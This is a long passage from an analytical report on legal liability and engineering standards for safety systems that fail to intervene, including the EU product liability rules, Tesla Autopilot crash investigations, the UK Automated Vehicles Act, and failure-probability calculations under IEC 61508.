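The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026; the original text said after 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date. Products already on the market stay under the old law. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries and does not bind Britain.

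Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and one of those the article lists applies directly to missed interventions. For "a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must consider "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose".

This wording helps claimants, but it does not make every failure to intervene a defect. Courts weigh the failure alongside other circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and the safety rules that apply to it. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire has failed in its purpose, but if its battery was flat and it had chirped a low-battery warning for weeks, a court could still find that it provided the safety people were entitled to expect.

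Claimants and manufacturers could also disagree about what counts as the product. The purpose of a car is transport, not preventing damage. But the directive defines "product" to include software and items built into other products, so a claimant could argue that the emergency braking software is itself a product and that its only purpose is to prevent damage. A manufacturer would probably reply that the claim concerns the whole car. Courts have yet to rule on this. Either way, the car's safety features affect what people are entitled to expect of it.

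The rules on evidence may matter more in practice. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard when the manufacturer holds the only log. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. For a self-driving system, that could mean explaining the system's classifications as well as providing the raw sensor data.

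A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose such evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. A shut-off that leaves the valve open with petrol all around it may well be an obvious malfunction. A car that fails to brake for a dark shape at the roadside is a much harder case, because a bystander cannot tell whether the system malfunctioned or reached a limit of its design.

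Claimants in the harder case can rely on Article 10(4). If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can presume the causal link on the same basis. Defendants may rebut all of these presumptions. For example, the manufacturer of a braking system could use the log to show that a driver had overridden the system.

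A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can also do so by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for a missed intervention years after selling the machine if it learned that the system failed to detect cyclists and could have sent a fix. It cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a third party, although the victim's own fault can reduce the amount.

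The directive covers death, injury and private losses, but not property that people use only for work. If it had applied at Buncefield, injured people could have used it to claim against the maker of the switch, but neighbouring companies with wrecked offices would have needed another legal basis.

### A car sold without automatic braking

In 2015, a Jeep Grand Cherokee travelling at high speed struck Melissa Varela's stopped car in Arizona, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter, Vivian. The Jeep had no automatic emergency braking. Its manufacturer, then part of Fiat Chrysler, made the feature standard on the two most expensive versions and optional on this one. Varela sued for negligence and defective design, arguing that the feature would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

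Her lawyer complained that the company bundled a safety feature with "moonroof and leather seats", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Jeep can be sued over girl’s death in north Phoenix*, which put the feature's cost to carmakers at about $100. Insurance Journal's *Arizona High Court Rules Jeep Can Be Sued Over Girl’s Death* (2022) reported that the company blamed "an inattentive driver" and said that the Jeep met every federal standard and that the technology cannot prevent all crashes.

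The company argued in court that federal policy barred the lawsuit. Its argument rested on pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including the duties that state courts enforce in injury claims. In 2017, NHTSA had refused a petition to make automatic braking compulsory. The company argued that the agency had deliberately left manufacturers free to innovate, and that a jury verdict against it would in effect impose the requirement the agency had rejected. It relied on *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the US Supreme Court barred a claim over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately encouraged a mix of restraint systems.

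The trial court accepted this argument, but the Arizona Supreme Court did not. Montgomery (2022) wrote for the court in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* that NHTSA had denied the petition for practical reasons. The agency thought that its safety ratings and the industry's voluntary promises would achieve about as much as a rule, which could take three years or more, and that it had more urgent work. None of this meant that automatic braking was best left unregulated. *Geier* concerned a regulation that deliberately offered a range of options, whereas NHTSA had issued no regulation on automatic braking. If the agency had any policy, it was to get the feature into cars quickly, and Montgomery thought a verdict for Varela might give manufacturers "a complementary shove".

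The reasoning is persuasive, because a regulator that is too busy to write a rule has not decided that the rule is unnecessary. But the court ruled only that Varela could sue and expressly declined to consider whether the Jeep was defective, so *Varela* does not establish a duty to fit automatic braking.

A jury applying the risk-utility test would have to compare the feature's cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the feature costs $100 per car and the jury values a life at $10 million. Ignoring the injuries it prevents and those caused by false braking, the feature is worth its cost if it prevents at least one death per 100,000 cars. The manufacturer's decision to fit it as standard on other versions of the same model is strong evidence that it was feasible. The harder issue is whether buyers of a cheaper car may reasonably choose to go without it, given that the person they hit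 had no say in the choice.

Marquette University Law School's *As We Approach our Autonomous Future*, a commentary on the case at an earlier stage, raised the wider possibility that courts will come to treat conventional cars as defective once automated ones are much safer. The new directive limits that argument for European claims by providing that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. In the United States, FMVSS 127 will not settle the question of liability even when it takes effect, because under federal law meeting a safety standard does not by itself exempt a manufacturer from liability. A jury could still find a manufacturer liable for a car that passes every braking test.

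### A car that obeys a full press of the accelerator

Ji Chang Son's case against Tesla raised the same question as the Katy crash. Son was parking a Model X at home in 2016 when it accelerated through the garage and into the living room. He sued in *Chang Son v. Tesla* (2016), and more owners later joined as plaintiffs. They claimed that the car had sped up by itself and that, even if a driver had pressed the wrong pedal, Tesla should have programmed the car not to accelerate at full power into a fixed object.

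The owners had a reasonable argument on the second theory. The car already had sensors and a computer that could have cut the power, and some versions could reach 60 mph in 2.9 seconds, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. *Tesla Unintended Acceleration Lawsuit* reported the owners' complaint that the automatic braking did not act when the computer interpreted the driver's input as a command for full acceleration. A driver who pressed the wrong pedal would therefore lose that protection when it was most useful.

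Tesla (2017) replied that its data showed human error in every incident, and disputed "that there is a legal duty to design a failsafe car". It argued that the owners were demanding something no manufacturer had ever done. Safety concerns also support the company's position, since a car that blocks acceleration because it misidentifies a shadow as a wall could leave its driver stranded on a railway crossing.

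The court did not rule on that duty when it decided the motion. ABA Journal reported the point as one of Tesla's arguments for dismissal, but the motion mentioned it only in passing and challenged other claims, mostly about warranties and consumer statutes. In June 2017, Judge James Selna let some of the contested claims continue, finding that the owners had sufficiently alleged a manufacturing defect and breach of warranty, according to Law360's *Tesla Can't Dodge Sudden Acceleration Suit* (2017). A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the decision does not show that Tesla's cars were defective or that a car must overrule its driver.

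Later events have mostly favoured Tesla on the facts. In *Investigation DP 20-001* (2021), NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in about 662,000 Teslas after concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. That conclusion undermines the theory that the cars sped up by themselves, but if anything it strengthens the case for protecting drivers against their own mistakes. In *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc* (2023), other owners argued in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that their Model X had accelerated by itself and that its collision-mitigation features were defective. The judge ruled for Tesla without a trial because the owners had not produced enough evidence for either theory. A claimant with better evidence could still argue that the collision-mitigation features were defective.

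It is also harder now to argue that a car cannot be designed to resist the accelerator. A feature in the Model X that hit Mallory Harcourt in December 2018 slowed the car when it sensed an obstacle, even though her son was pressing the accelerator, but the car was still doing six or seven mph when it reached her. UN Regulation No. 175, on pedal errors, came into force in 2025, and Japan plans to require protection against such errors on new automatic cars from 2028. Those rules deal with a car that starts from rest just in front of an obstacle, so they would not have covered a car already moving fast, as in Katy. Lawyers for Martha Avila's family would need to show that a safer response to the pedal was feasible at that speed and would not have created worse dangers elsewhere.

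### Who has the duty when the car is driving

When a car has driver assistance, the law normally still requires the person in the driver's seat to brake. A manufacturer can still be liable if its design invites misuse. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in *Benavides v. Tesla* a judge let a jury consider whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes the duty to brake from the person in the driver's seat when the government has authorised the car as self-driving.

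Each authorised car must have a company responsible for it, called the "authorised self-driving entity", which is often likely to be the manufacturer. The company must ensure that the car continues to drive itself safely and legally without a human watching. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car falls short, the regulator can order changes, fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the regulator false safety information or withholding safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

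The person who could take the controls is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, such as speeding or careless driving. They must still be fit to drive and remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the user happens to look up and sees the car failing to brake for a pedestrian but does nothing, they appear to commit no driving offence, though many people would think badly of them. The immunity follows from the Act's purpose of letting people stop watching the road. A duty to step in whenever they noticed danger would give them a reason not to look.

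The car can hand the duty back through a "transition demand", for example when it approaches roadworks that it cannot handle. It must issue a request that the user can perceive, allow enough time for the user to prepare and take over, and keep driving safely in the meantime. If the user has not taken over by the end of that period, the immunity ends but the company's duty continues, because an authorised car must also be able to respond safely, for example by stopping, when a user fails to take over.

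An investigator under this regime would therefore need the exact times of the demand, the end of the period and the impact. A warning like the one in Tempe, 0.2 seconds before impact, could not shift responsibility to the user. But the Tempe operator would not have had the immunity, because Uber was testing a car that depended on her to watch the road.

Where a car has no user-in-charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing it. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer pays for an accident that an automated car causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore do not have to work out who failed before they are paid. The government announced in 2025 that it planned to bring the full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

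### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for certain safety systems that use artificial intelligence. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Software that monitors a furnace for signs of an explosion fits the first part. Software with another purpose, such as scheduling maintenance on a gas network, could fit the second if its errors endanger people. The Act does not apply to an ordinary float switch, which contains no AI.

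The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include only some AI safety components. These are components in products that need an outside body's assessment under certain EU product laws, and those used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Cars are largely outside this part of the Act because lawmakers left their requirements to separate vehicle legislation, so the maker of an automatic braking system is not directly subject to the Act's reporting duty.

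The company that provides a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the national authority. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The company must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Medical devices mostly stay under their own reporting rules.

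This duty works better for false interventions than for missed ones. When a system shuts down a power line for no reason, people notice and ask why. When it fails to warn of an overload, people may blame the weather or the operator, and the provider may never learn that its software was involved. A provider might also think that a miss within the system's known error rate is not a malfunction, but that is a poor reason not to report a death, because the definition also includes incidents.

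As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to high-risk systems in infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Whether a company should have reported an incident therefore depends on the version of the Act in force on the day of the incident.

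## What users were led to expect the system to do

A system can meet every rule that applies to it and still surprise its user. Drivers seldom know exactly which conditions their car's automation is designed for, and they decide how closely to watch the road based on what they think it will handle. A driver who believes the car brakes for anything in front of it will look away in places where it does not brake.

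The system's name and advertising encourage this mistake, and experience then reinforces it. A car that slows smoothly behind other vehicles a thousand times gives its driver no hint that it might fail to detect a truck crossing the road. Most people also assume that if they can switch a function on, it is suitable for the road they are using. Drivers often cannot tell when the system has reached a limit. For example, glare that ruins a camera's image may be only a nuisance to a driver wearing sunglasses.

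American regulators once treated a driver's misjudgment of what a system could do as mainly the driver's responsibility. They increasingly treat such misjudgments as a safety problem in themselves. The argument over this began with a crash in Florida.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was driving his Tesla Model S across northern Florida using Autopilot. This was Tesla's name for the combination of Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Near Williston, an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the highway. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed Brown.

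The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was behind Brown. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Neither Brown nor the car braked or steered. His last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. Investigators did not establish why he was not watching the road. They found no sign of alcohol, drugs or fatigue, and no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, though damage made some checks inconclusive.

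The truck driver had a duty to give way, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to do so. His blood contained traces of cannabis, but investigators could not determine whether it had impaired him.

According to the car's data, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip. It monitored his attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those times he didn't do so until a chime sounded. At highway speed, the software could wait as long as five minutes before displaying the first message. A United Nations rule then about to take effect required lane-keeping systems to warn after 15 seconds.

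The car's automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not detect the truck. It would brake only if its camera and radar both detected a vehicle. The camera software recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and the radar was set up to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road matched neither.

### Why NHTSA found no defect

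NHTSA investigated about 44,000 Teslas after the crash and closed the case in January 2017. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) gives two main reasons for closing it, one about the brakes and one about the driver.

NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their automatic braking, and none had designed it to respond to crossing traffic. The agency also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most collisions with a car ahead, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. Earlier research had explained that braking for a crossing vehicle is difficult because the vehicle enters the sensors' view late, and a system sensitive enough to brake for it might also cause more false interventions. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's brakes had worked as designed and were in line with the best in the industry.

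NHTSA noted that Tesla used the manual, a user agreement and a message shown whenever drivers switched on Autosteer to tell them to stay attentive. But in US law a risk from misuse can count as a defect if the misuse is ordinary and foreseeable. NHTSA accepted that a distraction of more than seven seconds, as Brown's appeared to be, was "uncommon, but foreseeable". It therefore ordered Tesla to disclose what misuse its engineers had considered. They had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and NHTSA was satisfied that Tesla's safeguards addressed any unreasonable risk.

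The agency also calculated that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. Tesla then claimed that Autopilot cut accidents by 40 percent, as The Register's *Auto-makers told their autopilots need better safeguards* reported. The calculation does not support that claim, because it included every mile driven after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

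NHTSA's conclusion about the brakes is sound, but it shows only that Tesla was not behind its competitors. Brakes with this limitation could still have been unsafe in a car that let its driver go for minutes without touching the wheel.

The conclusion about misuse is weaker because it credits Tesla for an update released four months after the crash. The update made Autosteer unavailable to drivers who repeatedly ignored alerts, and it shortened the wait for the first alert to two minutes on a highway with no vehicle ahead. Brown made his last input 111 seconds before impact, so the new timer would not have prompted him then either. But he had let the chime sound so often that the update might have disabled Autosteer earlier in the trip.

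NHTSA stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. It also conceded in a footnote that drivers do not always read manuals and that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

### Why the NTSB criticised the design

The NTSB agreed that Tesla had not designed the car to detect a crossing truck, but concluded that Tesla should therefore have prevented drivers from using Autopilot where traffic crosses. US-27A, where Brown died, is a divided highway that side roads join directly. The manual said Autosteer was intended for roads with entry and exit ramps, yet the software allowed drivers to use it on any road with adequate lane markings. Tesla could have enforced the limit, since the car already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road and restrict its speed on some roads.

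Tesla was inconsistent about where drivers could use Autosteer, which makes it hard to blame a driver for using it outside the limits. It told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, which describes the stretch of US-27A where Brown crashed. The car's software classed the road as "preferred" and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote in a concurring statement that US-27A was "arguably a highway" and that very few owners read the manual.

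The board also objected to the way Autopilot checked for attention. Driving is mainly a visual task, and a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver is looking at the road. Several other carmakers relied on the same method, but Cadillac was about to sell a car with a camera that tracked the driver's head.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

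Brown's habits throughout the trip make overreliance the most likely explanation, although people also look away for too long in ordinary cars. He was an experienced user who had posted videos of Autopilot online, including one in which he credited it with saving him from a collision with a truck. His trust may have come from watching it succeed, in which case a better manual would have done little to reduce it.

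The two agencies reached different results partly because NHTSA must be able to establish a defect before it can force a recall, while the NTSB has no such burden. But the NTSB also asked the more useful question, because showing that a system worked as designed does not establish that the design was safe when people misjudge what the system can do.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that another Tesla on Autopilot struck a truck crossing a Florida highway on 1 March 2019, this time in Delray Beach, killing the Tesla's driver. A second such crash weakens the claim that warnings and an update had dealt with the risk, though it does not prove NHTSA wrong.

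### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after drivers using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, reported over a dozen such crashes. In 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. One reason, quoted by Klender, was that drivers in these crashes "may be compliant with the driver engagement strategy as designed", meaning that a driver could satisfy Tesla's checks and still not be ready to brake.

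Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all it had sold in the United States. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April after examining 956 reported crashes. It excluded about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was not involved. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, with enough time for an attentive driver to avoid it or soften the impact | 211 |
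| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally disengaged Autosteer | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

NHTSA's explanation was close to what the NTSB had argued in 2017. Drivers could use Autopilot almost everywhere, but it checked their attention weakly, and this combination led them to expect more than it could do. NHTSA concluded that in certain circumstances the controls and warnings were "insufficient for a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision". The crash counts show that the misuse NHTSA had called uncommon in 2017 was happening often enough to kill people. They leave out the distance driven, so they cannot show whether people drive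 more safely with Autopilot or without it.

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it agreed to release a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks. When the agency closed the investigation, it opened another into whether this remedy worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers could decline or reverse part of the update.

### Missing alerts in poor visibility

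NHTSA's current investigation deals with the gap more directly. It concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the system the driver in Katy had been using. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and to alert the driver.

NHTSA changed its description of the problem between opening the case in October 2024 and upgrading it to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) referred to a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. In the 2026 document of the same title, the alleged defect is a failure to detect that the system's performance has degraded "and to warn the driver appropriately". A manufacturer can defend the limits of a camera in fog, much as Tesla defended the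 limits of its brakes at Williston, more easily than it can defend leaving the driver unaware that the car has reached those limits.

The case is based on nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and NHTSA is examining six more. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. It began work on that update in June 2024, the day after submitting a report to NHTSA on the fatal crash of November 2023. The true number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

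In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked for Tesla's assessment of how well consumers' expectations match what the system can do in poor visibility. In 2017, NHTSA had asked which kinds of misuse Tesla's engineers had foreseen, but not what Tesla's customers believed.

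The investigation could lead to a recall, Transport Topics noted. On 6 August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). At that point the agency had alleged a defect but not found one.

### Names and advertising as evidence

ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* noted that in 2017 NHTSA treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of its investigation, although the German transport minister had criticised the name. Hart thought the name mattered. He wrote that airline pilots know they still have work to do when an autopilot is on, but that members of the public may conclude they have none.

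The agency's July 2026 letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla must state whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. When a driver asked on X about texting while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". When a post claimed that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso on the road and leaning the seat back until the steering wheel was out of reach.

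Statements like these are strong evidence of the impression a company gave, but weaker evidence of what any particular driver believed. The posts on X, for example, date from October 2024 or later, so they cannot have influenced anyone in the fatal crash of November 2023. To connect marketing to a crash, an investigator has to find out what the driver had seen beforehand and whether it concerned the function that failed. The driver's messages, purchase records and behaviour on earlier trips may help.

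California's Department of Motor Vehicles can act against misleading advertising even if nobody has crashed. In 2022 it accused Tesla of deceiving buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and by describing trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla pointed to its disclaimers. In December 2025 a judge ruled that the company had engaged in deceptive marketing, according to a CNBC report cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office. The department gave Tesla time to change its wording before any licence suspension took effect. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in the state. Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling.

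A ruling about advertising can help a claimant who relies on the consumer-expectations test, but it does not establish that a car was defective or that the advertising caused a crash. Marketing was also part of the evidence in *Benavides*.

### What drivers believe

In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent mistakenly thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33 percent thought so for any other system. Because the drivers had little other information, the difference is good evidence that the name itself raises expectations.

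The institute surveyed about 600 regular users in 2022 and found that 53 percent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a more modest name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Users' beliefs about a system probably depend at least as much on what it lets them do as on its name.

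In a more recent survey, Economist Enterprise questioned over 1,000 specialists in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology in ten countries, as reported in Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). Two-thirds believed that advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do, and 30 percent named misunderstanding or misuse of the systems as the leading cause of safety problems. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. The specialists' answers show that the concern is widespread in the industry, but they do not measure what drivers believe. The survey also polled more than 5,000 road users, and 88 percent supported tougher safety measures.

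### When a warning is an adequate answer

Tesla's reply has been consistent. After the NTSB's findings on the Williston crash, it promised to remain "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving and that drivers had to stay attentive. The reply has some merit, because Brown received seven reminders to hold the wheel in 41 minutes, and a driver who dismisses that many can't plausibly claim he wasn't warned.

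NHTSA accepted this answer in 2017 but rejected it in 2024, after gathering data on hundreds of crashes that showed how drivers behaved with the warnings in place. A manufacturer may reasonably rely on a warning when it launches a product, but its case is much weaker once its own data show that people are not following the warning.

Some warnings are easier for drivers to act on than others. BMW's manual warned that its cruise control would not slow down for cross traffic, which a driver can act on by watching junctions. Tesla's manual listed a handful of situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle, then added that its features might fail "for many other reasons". Guarding against unnamed failures requires constant vigilance, and the NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are bad at this.

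A warning is also a poor substitute for a safeguard the manufacturer could have built in. American product law generally reflects this principle, which counts against Tesla at Williston, where the car could identify the type of road but left the driver to decide whether to use the system there. A company cannot expect much protection from a footnote requiring "active supervision" if its chief executive is promoting a video of a driver who is not supervising.

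Warnings are still a good way to handle a system's limit when the limit is specific and the manufacturer has no practical way to enforce it. Suppose a bicycle rack blocks the sensor a car uses to brake automatically in reverse, and the car cannot detect the rack. If the manual and a label on the rack both carry a clear warning that automatic braking will not work with the rack fitted, a driver who reverses into a wall without looking has little ground for complaint.

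## How many missed interventions are tolerable

Safety systems will sometimes fail to intervene because switches stick, sensors misread, and no amount of spending can reduce the chance of a miss to zero. A single miss therefore does not prove that anyone was at fault. Whoever judges it has to find out what miss rate the duty holder had accepted, who accepted it, and whether the equipment still met that rate when the miss occurred.

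Suppose petrol rises to the shut-off switch on a storage tank once every ten years, and the switch fails on 0.88 percent of those occasions. One tank would overflow about once in 1,100 years. But a company with 1,000 such tanks should expect nearly one overflow a year, even if every technician does the job properly.

A miss is still evidence that a site maintains its switches badly. Suppose one site in ten runs its switches so badly that they fail 5.8 percent of the time. A miss raises the chance that a particular site is one of these from 10 percent to more than 40 percent. That is a good reason to investigate the site, but it doesn't meet even the civil standard of proof.

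### Integrity levels and test intervals

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades each protective task by its average probability of failure on demand. It has four safety integrity levels, and each allows one-tenth the failure probability of the level below, as exida's *Back to Basics 16 PFDavg* explains.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Misses per 10,000 demands |
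|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.1 to 1 |

Someone has to decide how many missed interventions are tolerable, normally after analysing how often the danger arises and how bad the result would be. The document recording that decision is the best evidence of the miss rate a company accepted.

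For a device that is normally idle, engineers can estimate the probability from two numbers. One is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, written λ: how often the device develops a fault that would stop it acting and that nobody would notice. The other is the time between proof tests, T. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device is broken is close to zero. It then rises in almost a straight line and reaches about λT just before the next test. If danger is equally likely to arise at any moment, the average chance of failure is half of that:

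Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, takes this formula from IEC 61508. In *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, Lundteigen and Rausand express the same quantity as the failure rate multiplied by the average downtime. The two formulas are equivalent because a fault that can begin at any point between tests lasts half the interval on average.

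Suppose a switch has two dangerous undetected failures per million hours. If the company tests it yearly, T is 8,760 hours and the probability of failure on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088, which is level 2. If the company tests it every three years instead, the probability rises to about 0.026, which is level 1. Whoever approved the longer interval accepted three times as many misses, and an investigator should ask whether that person knew this.

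HSE restricts the formula to systems that face danger no more than once a year and no more than twice between tests. The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and that a test reveals every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls the assumption about tests "overly optimistic for many applications", because a realistic test can be impractical or dangerous. Such a test might, for example, require a technician to overfill a petrol tank.

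Suppose the yearly test reveals nine faults in ten, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the switch after ten years. The probability becomes 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088, or about 0.017, which lowers the switch from level 2 to level 1 even though the schedule hasn't changed. exida's *The Key Variables Needed for PFDavg Calculation* likewise found that simplified formulas can make a system look a whole level better than it is. The calculation also assumes that a test leaves the device working, which was not true of the Buncefield switch.

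Operators can check these figures against their test records. In an example in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a device with roughly this failure rate goes about 56 years before a yearly test finds it broken, but a plant with 25 of them should find a broken one about every second year. If such a plant has recorded no failures in twenty years, its devices may be unusually good, but it is at least as likely that the tests could not reveal faults or that nobody recorded them.

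### Time spent switched off

Now suppose the company tests the switch every year but leaves it isolated, meaning switched off or bypassed, for 5 percent of the time, or about 18 days a year. An isolated switch fails on every demand, so the overall probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0088, or about 0.058. We can add the two because, as Lundteigen and Rausand note, the measure can include known downtime as well as hidden faults.

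Isolation accounts for six-sevenths of that figure. A switch that never broke would lower it only to 0.05, whereas halving the time in isolation would lower it to 0.034. An investigator who examines only the switch therefore misses most of the risk. The isolation log records when isolation occurred and who authorised each entry. The same arithmetic applies to a railway that runs trains with their automatic protection switched off.

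Even 0.058 may be too low, because it assumes that an overfill is no more likely when the switch is isolated than at any other time. At a depot where supervisors isolate the switch to fit in a large delivery, the tank is most likely to overfill on those days. If half of all overfills happened then, the switch would fail about half the time it was needed, even though it was available for 95 percent of the year.

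### The threshold for acting

A float switch responds only to the level of the petrol, but many other systems have to rely on uncertain evidence. With the same sensors and software, reducing missed interventions generally increases false ones, so the designers have to set a threshold for how probable danger must be before the system acts.

A short calculation gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability of danger, C_miss the cost of failing to act when the danger is real, and C_false the cost of acting when it is not. If the system does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

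p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for intervening is 1/101, or about 1 percent. In cases just above that threshold, about 99 interventions in 100 will turn out to be unnecessary. This follows from the weighting of the two errors, though the people affected may reasonably think the system is broken.

The formula can also be used to work out how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. A threshold of 10 percent makes sense only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 50 percent only if the two are equally bad. An investigator who finds the threshold in a design file can ask the people who approved it to justify the implied ratio. A threshold of 50 percent would be very hard to defend for a brake meant to protect pedestrians.

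The formula assumes, however, that acting removes the danger completely. If braking would prevent only half the harm, the threshold in the example rises to about 2 percent. The formula also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but a sudden stop that is harmless on an empty road may be deadly on ice. And it describes a single choice between acting and not acting, although a system can often wait briefly for better evidence. Uber's system held off braking for one second for this reason.

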